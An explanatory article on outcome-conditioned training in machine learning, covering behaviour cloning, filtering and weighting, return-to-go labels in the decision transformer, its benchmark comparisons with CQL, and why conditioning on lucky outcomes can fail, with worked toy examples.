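# Outcome-Conditioned Training Data: How the Choice of Training Distribution Shapes Model Behaviour

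## What does it mean to specify behaviour through the training distribution?

Outcome-conditioned training is a machine learning method in which a developer labels each training example with the result it led to, trains a model to predict the examples given their labels, and then gives the model a label to request that kind of result. The best-known case is the decision transformer of 2021, which labels recorded behaviour with the reward that followed it. The method belongs to a wider practice called distribution specification, in which a developer determines what a model learns to produce by choosing its training examples, their proportions and their labels. The developer does not write rules for how the model should act or set a score for it to raise.

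### Why a dataset can act as a specification

Most language models, and many models that play games or control robots, train on log-loss, also called cross-entropy. Given a context, the model assigns a probability to each thing that could come next. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what did come next, so it is large when the model is confident and wrong, and close to zero when the model is confident and right.

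Suppose that after some context the data continue with A seven times in ten and with B three times. A model's average loss, in natural logarithms, is lowest when it gives A a probability of 0.7. The loss is then 0.611, compared with 0.693 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.765 at 0.9. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves that, in general, the loss in each context is lowest when the predicted distribution matches how often each continuation followed that context in the data. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) expresses this as an equivalence between minimising expected log-loss and minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between the training data and the model. In the example, a prediction of 0.5 has a loss 0.082 above the minimum, which equals its divergence from the data.

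Whether A is better than B plays no part in this procedure. A developer who wants B nine times in ten would change the counts.

The proof assumes that every context occurs at least once, so the data do not directly determine the model's output in contexts that never occur. A real network also has limited size and shares its parameters across contexts, so it only approximates the frequencies in the data, and it handles missing contexts by generalising from similar ones. A model can also match the data and still be wrong. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) notes that the probabilities are well calibrated when the training data represent the real task.

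### Ten recorded games

The vocabulary for recorded behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, and a small game can introduce it. A player must cross a river by stepping stones or a rope bridge. The player chooses one at the start, then walks until they reach the far bank or fall in. They score one point for reaching the far bank and nothing otherwise.

The player's position is the state, each choice is an action, and the points are rewards. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards from one episode, which here means one game. The return is the total reward over the episode, so 1 for a crossing and 0 for a fall. The behaviour policy is whatever chose the actions in the recordings, which could be one person, a program, or a mixture of both.

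Say there are ten recordings. In seven, the player took the stones and got across once. In the other three, the player took the bridge and also got across once. That makes two wins and eight losses.

Offline reinforcement learning is learning to act from a fixed set of recordings like this one. *Rethinking Goal-conditioned Supervised Learning and Its Connection to Offline RL* (2022) adds that the learner has no contact with the environment during training and may not know the policies that produced the data. The simplest approach is behaviour cloning, which predicts the recorded action from the state and ignores how the game ended. By the histogram result, a clone of the river players takes the stones 70% of the time. If the recorded success rates hold, it also wins two games in ten, as they did. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes that such copying can still succeed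 if most of the data come from experts.

Longer games pose a further difficulty, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) discuss as covariate shift in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. Small errors carry the clone into states that the recordings barely cover, where its predictions are worse, and the errors compound.

### Filtering, weighting and labelling

Three methods can produce a different policy from the same ten games. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) lists them as "conditional, filtered, or weighted" imitation. All three keep the supervised training and change what goes into it.

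Filtering removes examples from the training data, usually by ranking trajectories by return and keeping the top few per cent. In this example, the developer keeps the two winning trajectories, one by the stones and one by the bridge, and the model learns to take each route half the time.

Weighting keeps all ten games but counts some more heavily. If each win counts four times, the stones have a total weight of 10 (six losses and one win) and the bridge a weight of 6 (two losses and one win), so the model takes the stones 62.5% of the time. Including each win four times in the file would have the same effect. A finer version weights individual actions by their advantage, which is how much better an action is expected to turn out than the behaviour policy's average in the same state. The bridge succeeded once in three tries and the stones once in seven, against an average of one in five,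 so the bridge has a positive advantage and the stones a negative one.

Labelling, or conditioning, keeps every game at its original weight and adds the game's outcome, ω, as an input. Cloning fits π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s, and labelling fits π(a | s, ω). The model now learns one histogram for won games, where the split is even, and another for lost games, where the player took the stones in six games out of eight.

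| Training set | How often the model takes the stones | What a user can request |
|---|---|---|
| All ten games, no labels | 70% | Nothing |
| The two wins only | 50% | Nothing |
| All ten games, wins counted four times | 62.5% | Nothing |
| All ten games, labelled "won" or "lost" | 50% on "won", 75% on "lost" | Either result |

The labelled model has no single default behaviour. If someone gives it labels as often as they occur in the data, with "won" one time in five, its behaviour averages 70% stones, the same as the plain clone's.

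The methods are more similar than they look. In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) start from the standard problem of finding the policy with the highest return whose trajectories stay within a set divergence of the recorded ones. The solution multiplies the probability of each trajectory by exp(Z/β), where Z is the trajectory's return and β controls how strongly high returns are favoured. They then split the result into the distribution of returns, which shifts towards higher values, and the distribution of trajectories given their return, which stays as it was in the data.

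Weighting is therefore equivalent to using a labelled model and changing how often each label is requested. In the river game, a weight of four corresponds to β of about 0.72 and raises the share of wins from 20% to 50%. The average of the 50% and 75% figures is then 62.5%, as in the table. Filtering is the extreme case, in which only the wins have any weight. Filtering and weighting fix the mix during training, whereas labels let whoever uses the model choose it later.

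Emmons and colleagues found that the networks that performed best on labelled data were generally larger than those common in imitation learning. This makes sense if one network has to represent all the poor policies as well as the good one.

They also compared the alternatives on simulated control tasks, scored so that 0 is random play and 100 is an expert. On a set of running and hopping tasks, plain cloning averaged 39.6, cloning the top tenth of trajectories 56.2, and labelling with reward 54.7. In mazes that a four-legged robot had to cross, plain cloning averaged 16.7 and cloning only the successful runs 41.4. Labelling with reward scored 25.6, while labelling with the place the robot went to scored 53.5. These results suggest that labelling is not always better than filtering when there is one fixed aim, and that the choice of label can matter more than whether the data is labelled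 at all.

Filtering the training data can lower or raise performance, depending on the dataset. In one small set of kitchen demonstrations, every run was complete and correct, and keeping only the top tenth cut the score from 65.0 to 4.0, presumably because so little data remained. The same filter raised the score from 38.0 to 66.0 on a related dataset in which only some runs did the tasks in order.

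### The contrast with reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy plays a game, receives a score, is updated to raise that score, and plays again. The basic policy-gradient method, as Gammelli and colleagues describe it, raises the log-probability of actions that led to high returns and lowers it for actions that led to low ones. A single update is much like weighted cloning, since both multiply the log-probability of an action by some measure of how good the outcome was. Unlike weighted cloning, this kind of reinforcement learning draws its games from the policy's own latest play, so each update changes the data for the next.

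The river game shows how much that matters, assuming the recorded success rates are the true ones. The original players' wins are split evenly between the stones and the bridge. If a model trained to copy those wins plays new games, 70% of its wins will come by the bridge. Training on those wins and playing again raises the share to about 84%, and further rounds bring it closer to 100%. The chance of winning rises from 20% towards a limit of 33%. A model trained only once, on the wins from the original ten games, takes each route half the time and wins about 24% of its games.

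Even that modest gain is not guaranteed. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) proved that imitating experience labelled with its outcomes does not necessarily improve the policy.

### Where the method came from

Labelling recorded behaviour after the event began with goals. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, credit the practice to work by Kaelbling in 1993. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, revived it with the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot is useless as an example of how to score, but it would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Their method stores every step of an episode twice, once with the goal the episode missed and once with a goal it reached.

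Hindsight Experience Replay tested relabelling past attempts with the outcomes they reached on a puzzle in which the player flips bits one at a time to match a target pattern. The player loses a point for every step that doesn't reach the target. A standard learner could solve puzzles of up to 13 bits, and with relabelling it could solve puzzles of up to 50. The training was still reinforcement learning, because the learner used the new labels to estimate future reward rather than to imitate the recorded actions.

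In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) at Salesforce Research trained a 1.63-billion-parameter language model on 140 gigabytes of text, with a label called a control code at the start of each sequence. They took the codes from structure that already came with the text, such as its source website, its URL, or the star rating on a product review. The loss is the usual log-loss, except that every prediction also depends on the code.

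Given the code for reviews and a rating of 5.0, CTRL writes a review praising a hair product, and with a rating of 1.0 it writes a complaint about a flimsy phone case. The rating reflects the reviewer's opinion of the product, not the quality of the review, so CTRL's labels describe a kind of text and are outcomes only in a loose sense. Later language models use labels for the quality of the text itself.

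Two groups proposed conditioning on reward at about the same time, at the end of 2019. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) reverses the conventional approach of predicting reward from actions. Its model takes a command of the form "this much reward within this much time" as input and predicts the actions. Any two moments in a recorded run define a command that the run fulfilled, so a single run of 1,000 steps yields about half a million training examples.

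Srivastava and colleagues turned this into a working algorithm. They want to learn a function that counts what share of recorded segments began with a given action, among those that start in a given state, last a given number of steps and collect a given return. The last row of the river table is the same calculation without the time limit. Exact matches become rare in larger problems, so the team trains a neural network to approximate this share.

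The other group, Kumar and colleagues, argued that actions with mediocre results are good supervision for a mediocre policy. If each example is labelled with how well it went, the model can be trained without expert data.

Both groups' agents kept playing under increasingly ambitious requests and trained on the results, rather than learning only from fixed recordings. Srivastava and colleagues also kept only the best runs in memory, combining filtering with labelling, and warned that the finished agent might no longer reliably follow commands for low returns. Srivastava and colleagues' agents beat some established algorithms on some tasks, while Kumar and colleagues reported that theirs performed significantly worse than the best reinforcement learning methods of the time.

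### Hindsight information matching

Furuta, Matsuo and Gu (2021), in *Generalized Decision Transformer for Offline Hindsight Information Matching*, showed that goals, returns and whole demonstrations fit one scheme for labelling trajectories. Let I(τ) be any statistic of a trajectory τ from some step onwards, such as the final state, the sum of the rewards, a histogram of the rewards, or the trajectory itself. The task is to learn a policy π(a | s, z) that produces trajectories whose statistic is close to a requested value z, by minimising the expected divergence D(I(τ), z).

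Once a trajectory τ exists, setting z to the statistic I(τ) makes the divergence zero, so every recording, however poor, is a perfect example of some request. *Hindsight Experience Replay* relabels trajectories this way, using the final state as the statistic. Upside-down reinforcement learning, reward-conditioned policies and the decision transformer use the sum of rewards, and imitation from a single demonstration uses the entire trajectory. The survey of these methods covers only control, but CTRL works the same way, using the source or rating of a text as its statistic.

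Furuta and colleagues also explain why imitation became the usual way to train on such labels. Reinforcement learning has to optimise the divergence directly, which is hard for statistics such as a histogram or a full trajectory. Cloning works with any statistic because it needs only the recorded actions and their labels.

However, the zero divergence describes only the recording. The one player who crossed by the stones appears there as a flawless example of winning, even though six out of seven players who take the stones fall into the river.

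## How is a decision transformer dataset built, and how is an outcome requested?

One label per game was enough in the river game because the player made only one choice. Most tasks involve many choices, and a single label for the whole episode would mark good and bad choices the same. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) therefore labels each step with its return-to-go, the reward the player collected from that step to the end of the episode. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, which predicts the next item, or token, in a sequence from the tokens before it.

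### From recordings to training examples

Two walks on a small map can serve as the recordings. A walker moves from place to place until they reach the goal, G, and each move costs a point, so every reward is −1. Walk 1 goes from A to B, then to C, then to G. Walk 2 goes from D to B and then straight to G. The return-to-go at step t is the sum of the rewards from that step to the last one, T:

R̂(t) = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)

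| Walk | Place | Return-to-go | Recorded move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −3 | to B |
| 1 | B | −2 | to C |
| 1 | C | −1 | to G |
| 2 | D | −2 | to B |
| 2 | B | −1 | to G |

Each step then becomes three tokens, in the order return-to-go, state, action. Walk 1 becomes the sequence −3, A, "to B", −2, B, "to C", −1, C, "to G". The sequence does not include the individual rewards. A mask in the transformer hides later tokens, so when the model predicts the move from B, its input includes the −2, the state B and the whole previous step, but not the move itself.

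In real tasks, a state may be a list of joint angles or a screen image. A learned layer converts each return, state and action into a vector of the same length. If the states are images, a convolutional network converts them instead. The model also learns a vector for each time step and adds it to that step's return, state and action vectors.

Episodes can run to a thousand steps, so the model trains on windows of K consecutive steps, or 3K tokens. Chen and colleagues set K to 20 for most of their simulated robots, 30 for most Atari games and 50 for Pong. The developer has to compute the returns-to-go before cutting the windows. With K = 2, the first window of walk 1 covers the moves from A and B, which lose two points in total. Their labels are −3 and −2 because they also count the point lost after the window ends.

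Bista (2026) notes in a chapter of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that returns may be far larger than the other inputs, so developers usually divide them by a constant. If the constant is too small, the return dominates the input, and if it is too large, the return may have no effect on the model's output. Bista adds that windows with fewer than K steps need padding, which the training code has to mask so that the model does not learn patterns from it.

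The training loss includes only the predicted actions. Chen and colleagues also tried predicting the states and returns, and found no improvement. When the actions come from a fixed list, such as joystick positions, the loss is log-loss. As in the histogram result from the river game, the ideal model then gives each action a probability equal to how often it followed the given return-to-go, state and recent history in the training data.

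For continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, the decision transformer uses squared error instead. This error is lowest at the average of the recorded actions, so the model learns to predict that average. If half the recorded drivers steered left around an obstacle and half steered right, the prediction with the lowest error is to drive straight into it. Bista gives a similar warning about simple policies for drones and robots, where several actions may be valid but their average is not.

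### Why the label counts future reward

An action can change only the rewards that come after it, so a request for an outcome has to concern future reward. On the map, both walkers had lost one point when they reached B. A past-reward label would therefore be −1 for both, and would not distinguish the detour through C from the direct move to G. The return-to-go at B does distinguish them, because it is −2 for the detour and −1 for the direct move. Past reward is also always zero at the start of an episode, so it could not be used to request an outcome there.

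Labelling every step with the total return of its episode would separate the moves at B, but the label would also include rewards from earlier steps. Suppose a third walker wandered for ten moves before reaching B and then went straight to G. Their total would be −11, so the model would learn the direct move from B as an example of poor play. The return-to-go for that move is −1, the same as in walk 2.

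The past rewards can still be recovered from the sequence, since each one is the difference between two successive returns-to-go. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that this information is redundant. If the observations and actions so far already determine what the agent can know about its situation, only the latest return-to-go can add anything useful. In their version, the transformer reads only observations and actions, and the latest return-to-go adjusts its output just before the action prediction. This cuts the input from three tokens per timestep to two, and it outperformed the original on simulated walking and running tasks.

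The earlier states and actions are harder to do without. When Chen and colleagues cut the window to a single step, the score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 on the Atari game Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong. They suggest that the recordings mix many policies, and that a few recent steps help the model identify which policy it is continuing. This would also explain some of the difference from the reward-conditioned policies of 2019, which chose each action from only the current state and the requested return.

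### Entering a request

To run the model, the user enters a target return and the environment supplies the first state. The model predicts an action, the agent carries it out, and the environment produces a reward and a new state. The program subtracts the reward from the target, adds the new target and state to the sequence, and runs the model again on the latest K steps. This loop repeats until the episode ends.

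The subtraction matches how the training labels are calculated, where each return-to-go equals the previous one minus the reward in between. If the user requests 100 points and the agent collects 30, the remaining request is 70. Without the subtraction, the program would request another 100 points at every step. The return-to-go in a recording always reaches zero after the last reward, but when the model is running, whatever remains at the end is the amount by which the agent missed its target.

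On the map, a user might request −3 at A. The only recorded move from A is to B, so the model chooses it. The move has a reward of −1, and subtracting that from −3 leaves a request of −2. At B, the recorded walk with −2 remaining went to C, so the model does the same, and from C a request of −1 leads to G. The agent has reproduced walk 1 and achieved the requested −3, but it took an unnecessary detour through C, even though walk 2 contains the direct move from B to G.

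The program can find the shorter route by looking up the highest return-to-go recorded at each place, instead of carrying a request forward. At A the highest is −3, and the agent moves to B. At B the recordings contain −2 and −1, so the program picks −1 and the agent moves straight to G. The route A–B–G joins the start of one walk to the end of the other. It loses two points and does not appear in the recordings.

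A request of −2 at A could produce the same route, because one subtraction would turn it into −1 at B. But no recorded walk from A scored −2, so the user would have to guess that such a route exists, and the model would have to handle a combination of place and request that is absent from its training data.

Chen and colleagues use the second procedure in their graph demonstration. They generated 1,000 random walks of ten steps on a graph with 20 nodes and trained a transformer to predict both returns-to-go and actions. At each node, the model assigns a probability to each possible remaining path length k. The program multiplies this probability by (T + 1 − k)¹⁰, where T is the maximum length, to give shorter paths more weight. This is a softer version of taking the highest return. If paths of one and two steps were equally common at B and T were 10, the one-step path would receive about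 74% of their combined weight.

The model's paths were nearly as short as possible, even though it had trained only on random walks. It may have copied some of them, since a random walk can contain a shortest path by chance. But no recorded walk contained the whole path for 15.8% of the generated paths, so the model must have joined pieces of different walks to produce those. Chen and colleagues did not use the weighting in their other experiments, where the user enters a number and the program counts it down. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence that the standard decision transformer can join walks.

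### The original results

The decision transformer's main competitor in 2021 was conservative Q-learning, or CQL. Q-learning estimates the return that each action will lead to and selects the actions with the highest estimates. It updates each estimate partly from its own estimates for the next state. With fixed recordings, the learner may overestimate an action that nobody tried, and it can't test the action to correct the error, which can spread to other estimates. CQL counters this by lowering its estimates for actions outside the data. The decision transformer makes no such estimates, and Chen and colleagues conjecture that this is why it works without a similar correction.

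The decision transformer's Atari experiments used 1% of the steps recorded while an earlier game-playing agent, DQN, was training and improving, or 500,000 steps out of 50 million. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a professional gamer, the decision transformer scored 267.5 on Breakout against 211.1 for CQL, though its three training runs varied widely. On Qbert, it scored 15.4 against CQL's 104.2. The two methods were close on Pong, at 106.1 and 111.9, and both did very poorly on Seaquest, at 2.5 and 1.7.

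The second set of experiments used D4RL, a public collection of recordings from simulated control tasks. Three of the tasks, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, involve legged robots, and each has three datasets. The "medium" recordings come from a policy about a third as good as an expert, "medium-replay" contains everything an agent did while training up to that level, and "medium-expert" adds expert play to the medium recordings. The team also made similar datasets for Reacher, a goal-reaching task that isn't in D4RL. Scores are scaled so that an expert gets 100.

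Without Reacher, the decision transformer averaged 74.7 and CQL 63.9. With Reacher, Chen and colleagues give averages of 69.2 and 54.2.

The comparison was unfair to CQL. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) and *Transformer in Transformer as Backbone for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) both point out that Chen and colleagues had copied CQL's scores from experiments on an older version of the datasets, which generally gives lower results. On the newer version, CQL averages 77.6 over the nine robot datasets and the decision transformer averages 74.7. Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) reran both methods in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* and found a larger gap, with CQL at 83.6 and the decision transformer at 77.5.

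The decision transformer compares more favourably with CQL when rewards are rare. Chen and colleagues changed the Hopper datasets so that the agent received its whole reward at the last step. On the medium-replay data, the decision transformer's score fell from 82.7 to 78.5 and CQL's from 48.6 to 2.0. Bhargava and colleagues made the same change to all nine robot datasets, and the decision transformer averaged 76.6 to CQL's 40.8.

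This is mostly due to how the data is labelled. Moving the reward to the end of the episode leaves the first return-to-go unchanged and makes every later one equal to it, so each step is still labelled with the episode's total return. Q-learning, by contrast, has to pass the final reward back through its estimates one step at a time.

A method based on value estimates can still perform well when rewards are rare. *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) tested a four-legged robot on four datasets. With frequent rewards, the decision transformer averaged 97.2 and CQL, which uses value estimates, averaged 105.4. With rare rewards, the decision transformer averaged 98.5 and CQL 96.9, but this difference is very small given how much individual runs varied.

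The original paper's Key-to-Door experiment tests whether a method can connect a result to a much earlier action. An agent passes through a room with a key, then an empty room, then a room with a door. It receives a reward for reaching the door only if it picked up the key at the start. In the recorded episodes, the agent acts at random and succeeds about 3% of the time.

| Training data | Decision transformer | CQL | Cloning everything | Cloning only successes |
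|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random episodes | 71.8% | 13.1% | 1.4% | 69.9% |
| 10,000 random episodes | 94.6% | 13.3% | 1.6% | 95.1% |

The decision transformer learned to succeed most of the time, even though almost all of its training data showed failure. Chen and colleagues also trained a version that predicted the return. Its predicted chance of a reward changed with events during the episode, and it attended mostly to the steps where the agent picked up the key or reached the door.

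Yet plain cloning does just as well in this task once the developer removes the failures. Every episode has a return of either 1 or 0, so requesting a 1 selects almost the same examples as removing the episodes with a return of 0.

### Is it only cloning the best examples?

Chen and colleagues examined this possibility by cloning only the best X per cent of steps, ranked by the return of their episode. They call this percentile behaviour cloning. As X shrinks, the method approaches copying the single best trajectory.

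The table gives their results for four values of X. The D4RL row averages the medium and medium-replay datasets, including Reacher, but not medium-expert, so its figures are lower than the averages above.

| Task | Decision transformer | Best 10% | Best 25% | Best 40% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL average | 56.1 | 56.7 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 39.5 |
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
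| Qbert | 15.4 | 6.6 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

On D4RL, cloning the best tenth of the data scores slightly higher than the decision transformer. The gap is a little larger than in the table, because the decision transformer's printed average is 56.1 but its eight scores average 54.9. Requesting a high return from the decision transformer seems to produce much the same behaviour as cloning the high-return episodes.

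The same filter works badly on Atari. Training on the best tenth of episodes gives 28.5 on Breakout, about a tenth of the decision transformer's score, and 2.5 on Pong. Scores mostly rise as the developer puts the worse episodes back. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a tenth of the Atari recordings is too little to learn from, whereas the decision transformer can learn about the game from every episode and use the labels to tell good play from bad.

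The number of steps cannot be the whole explanation, because filtering works well on the medium-replay datasets, where a tenth of the data is between about 2,500 and 40,000 steps, compared with 50,000 for Atari. A more likely reason is that the Atari models have to learn to interpret screen images, which takes more examples than reading a short list of joint positions. Examples of poor play can be just as useful as good play for learning what the screen shows.

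Bhargava and colleagues tested how well CQL, the decision transformer and behaviour cloning tolerate poor data. They sorted the D4RL episodes by return, trained on the best few per cent and then added progressively worse ones. CQL reached its highest score with about 5% of the data and sometimes declined as more was added. The decision transformer needed about 20%, but further data never made it worse. Behaviour cloning did best on a small selection of good episodes and got much worse as poorer ones were added.

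A fair test of filtering must also account for how the developer chooses X. The early version of Chen and colleagues' paper calls percentile cloning unrealistic because finding the best X means trying several clones in the environment, which offline reinforcement learning doesn't allow. Omori, Dong and Ross avoided this problem in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) by fixing X at 10 in advance. They used the D4RL datasets with all the reward at the last step, where the decision transformer had looked strongest against CQL. A small, simple network that cloned the best tenth beat the decision transformer on seven of nine datasets and averaged 78.2 against 75.4. The decision transformer had about twice as many parameters and took about three times as long to train.

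Omori and colleagues explain the similarity by considering a decision transformer without return labels, which is just a behaviour clone if the current state contains all the information that matters. When the reward comes only at the end, adding the labels does little more than mark each trajectory as good or bad, which the filter also does. They also trained a decision transformer on the filtered data, and its average dropped to 72.9. This suggests the decision transformer learns something from the poor episodes, but not enough to beat the simpler method on these tasks.

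A developer who wants one robot policy that performs as well as possible therefore has only a modest reason to use return labels. The labels help most when there are too few good examples to learn from alone.

### How closely do results follow requests?

Chen and colleagues varied the target return over a wide range and recorded the average return the agent achieved. They used the four Atari games and the medium-replay datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Reacher. Requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task, and almost equal on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. These are averages, and chance or missing data can still make the achieved return differ from the requested one.

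The model's play matches low targets as well as high ones. In a task with a single reward for success, a user can request failure by entering 0. Chen and colleagues also warn that someone with bad intentions could design the rewards, and requesting a high return would then produce behaviour that nobody else wants.

The target returns in the main experiments were often unrealistic. The team used roughly the best return in the data for Breakout and Pong, and about five times the best return for Qbert and Seaquest, after trying multiples of one, three and five. For most of the robots, they requested expert-level returns, even from models trained on the medium datasets, which contain no expert play. For HalfCheetah, whose recorded returns were relatively low, half the expert level worked better.

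No example in the dataset matches a target of five times the best recorded return. When such a target works, it is because the network has learned that higher target returns go with better play and extrapolates from that pattern. Chen and colleagues reported that on Seaquest the model could sometimes extrapolate beyond the best episode in its data. Bista cautions that such targets can also take the model outside the range where its training is useful, while targets that are too low lead it to imitate mediocre play.

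High targets have nevertheless become normal. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) describes the starting target as generally higher than the theoretical maximum return. Such a target serves as an instruction to do as well as possible, and subtracting the reward at each step never brings the remaining target to zero. Other work, such as *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026), keeps to the original ideal of one model that contains a separate policy for every target return.

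## What policy does conditioning on an outcome produce, and when does it fail?

A decision transformer can miss its target even with unlimited data and a network that fits the data perfectly. The failure comes from the policy that perfect training would produce, which can be derived in a short calculation.

### The formula for the conditioned policy

Take all the recordings that pass through a state s, and ask what share of them took action a and went on to reach outcome ω. There are two ways to calculate this. One starts with the share that took a, written μ(a | s) for the behaviour policy, and multiplies it by the share of those that reached ω. The other starts with the share that reached ω and multiplies it by the share of those that took a, which is what the model learns to predict. Both give the same number, so dividing by the overall share that reached ω gives:

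π(a | s, ω) = μ(a | s) × P(ω | s, a) / P(ω | s)

This is Bayes' rule, which Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) use in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* to analyse every method that conditions on a return. The decision transformer is the case where the state includes the episode's history.

In the river game, 70% of the players took the stones, one in seven of those got across, and one player in five got across overall. The formula gives 0.7 × (1/7) / (1/5), or 50%, which matches the earlier count.

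The fraction at the end compares an action's chance of reaching the outcome with the average chance. The model multiplies this fraction by how common the action was in the data. An action that never appears in the data therefore has probability zero whatever outcome is requested, and a common action with a low success rate can get more probability than a rare action with a high one. Players who took the stones got across less than half as often as players who took the bridge, but the model takes the stones half the time.

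So the model reproduces what the people who got this result did. Someone who wants to cross the river would do better to take the bridge every time, because it gives the best chance of getting across.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) calculates how much conditioning improves a policy when every episode either succeeds or fails. For a single decision, the relative gain equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their average, with each action weighted by how often the recorded players took it. In the river game, this is 19%, which accounts for the rise from 20% to about 24%. Over several decisions, the gain is at least this large.

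The gain can also be tiny. Suppose players choose equally often between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Conditioning on success raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the gain from always choosing the better action.

The gain is never negative, so exact conditioning on success cannot do worse than the behaviour policy. The gain also measures how far the conditioned policy has moved from the behaviour policy, so Russo points out that a developer can estimate it by comparing the two policies, without running the new one. If they are nearly identical, conditioning on the labels has produced little improvement.

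### Good results that came from luck

This guarantee applies when the label marks what the user wants. Someone who enters a high target return usually wants a high average return, but the recordings that reached the target may be poor examples of how to get one.

Suppose a player can take 1 point for certain, or gamble on a 1% chance of 10 points and otherwise nothing. In 2,000 recordings, half the players took the certain point and half gambled, and 10 of the gamblers won. A user who wants as many points as possible enters 10 as the target, the best return in the data. Everyone who scored 10 had gambled, so the model gambles every time. It averages 0.1 points, although the certain option gives 1 and the recorded players averaged 0.55.

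The 990 losing gambles in the training data are labelled 0, so they don't affect what the model does when the request is 10. Dividing by P(ω | s) also removes the information about how rare the wins were. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with the same gamble, but with payoffs ten times as large. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a high request favours actions with a high upper tail of returns over actions with a high average return.

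Requesting a return of 1 would solve this game if the user knew that 1 was the best reliable return. In some other games, no request works. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three options. Option A wins 5 or loses 15 with equal chance, option B wins 1 or loses 6 with equal chance, and option C always wins 1. The recorded players chose each option equally often.

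| Requested return | What the model does | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Always takes A | −5 |
| 1 | Takes B one time in three, otherwise C | −0.17 |
| −6 | Always takes B | −2.5 |
| −15 | Always takes A | −5 |

The players who scored 1 were everyone who took C and the lucky half of those who took B, so the model takes B a third of the time. It averages −0.17 at best, while always taking C would average 1.

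Paster and colleagues trace the failure to the set of recordings that share a label. Among the recordings that scored 1, option B never loses, so the model in effect learns to play a game in which chance is always favourable. Nobody could produce that set of recordings by playing the real game, where B loses half the time.

They also prove that a perfectly trained model can meet a request every time if and only if the label adds no information about what the environment does next, once the earlier states and actions are known. This limits the argument of Furuta and colleagues that every recording is a perfect example of some request. A recording is a perfect example only if repeating its actions would produce the same result.

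In the D4RL robot tasks and Atari games, repeating the same actions nearly always brings the same result, so the original experiments did not reveal the problem. Paster and colleagues list conversation, driving and navigating an unfamiliar place as tasks where repeating the same actions does not reliably bring the same result.

Requesting a high outcome can still be useful when outcomes depend partly on luck. Russo considers 100 options, of which 99 have an average result of 0.5, with most results near 0 or 1. The last option has an average result of 0.9 and varies little. Keeping only recordings above a fairly high threshold favours the reliable option, because its results nearly always pass and those of the others often fail. If the threshold is too high, the volatile options' results pass more often than the reliable one's, and the policy becomes worse than the recorded behaviour.

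Russo also gives a label that keeps the guarantee. The developer scales all returns to lie between 0 and 1, then marks each recording as a success with probability equal to its scaled return. This amounts to weighting each recording by its return. In the two-option game, it marks 10% of the certain plays and 1% of the gambles as successes. When conditioned on success, the policy then takes the certain point ten times in eleven, gambles otherwise, and averages 0.92 points.

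### Labels that leave luck out

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, labels each recording with the average return of recordings that show similar behaviour. To group similar recordings, it first uses a neural network to sort them into clusters. A second network predicts the next state from the history and the cluster, and ESPER trains the clustering network to make those predictions worse, which removes information about chance events from the clusters. ESPER also trains the clustering network to make the player's actions easier to predict, so that different ways of playing end up in different clusters.

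ESPER then estimates the average return of each cluster and trains a decision transformer with those averages as labels. In the three-option game, each ideal cluster contains one option, and the labels are −5, −2.5 and 1. When asked for an average return of 1, the model now always chooses option C.

The team compared ESPER with the decision transformer and CQL, the value-based method from the original experiments. They used the three-option game, a simplified 2048 number puzzle, and Connect Four. The Connect Four opponent had a 20% chance of failing to defend the rightmost column, and some recordings came from a player who always played there. The table shows the best average return each method reached, where 1 is the maximum.

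| Game | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three options | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The decision transformer's Connect Four score is uncertain because the paper gives two different figures, and the one in its text is no more than 0.2. ESPER scores higher than both. ESPER also followed requests more closely. In the game 2048, users could set its win rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%.

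ESPER depends on a network that predicts the environment reasonably well, and Paster and colleagues warn that training two networks against each other is sensitive to the choice of settings. Yang and colleagues add that ESPER does not account for randomness in the rewards. They also note that ESPER gives two very different ways of playing the same label if their average returns are equal, and the model then mixes them.

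Dichotomy of Control replaces the return with z, a learned summary of the rest of the episode. Training requires that, at every step, z add no information about the reward or next state beyond what the history and the action just taken provide (zero conditional mutual information). The summary can therefore reveal the player's later actions, but not whether the player was lucky.

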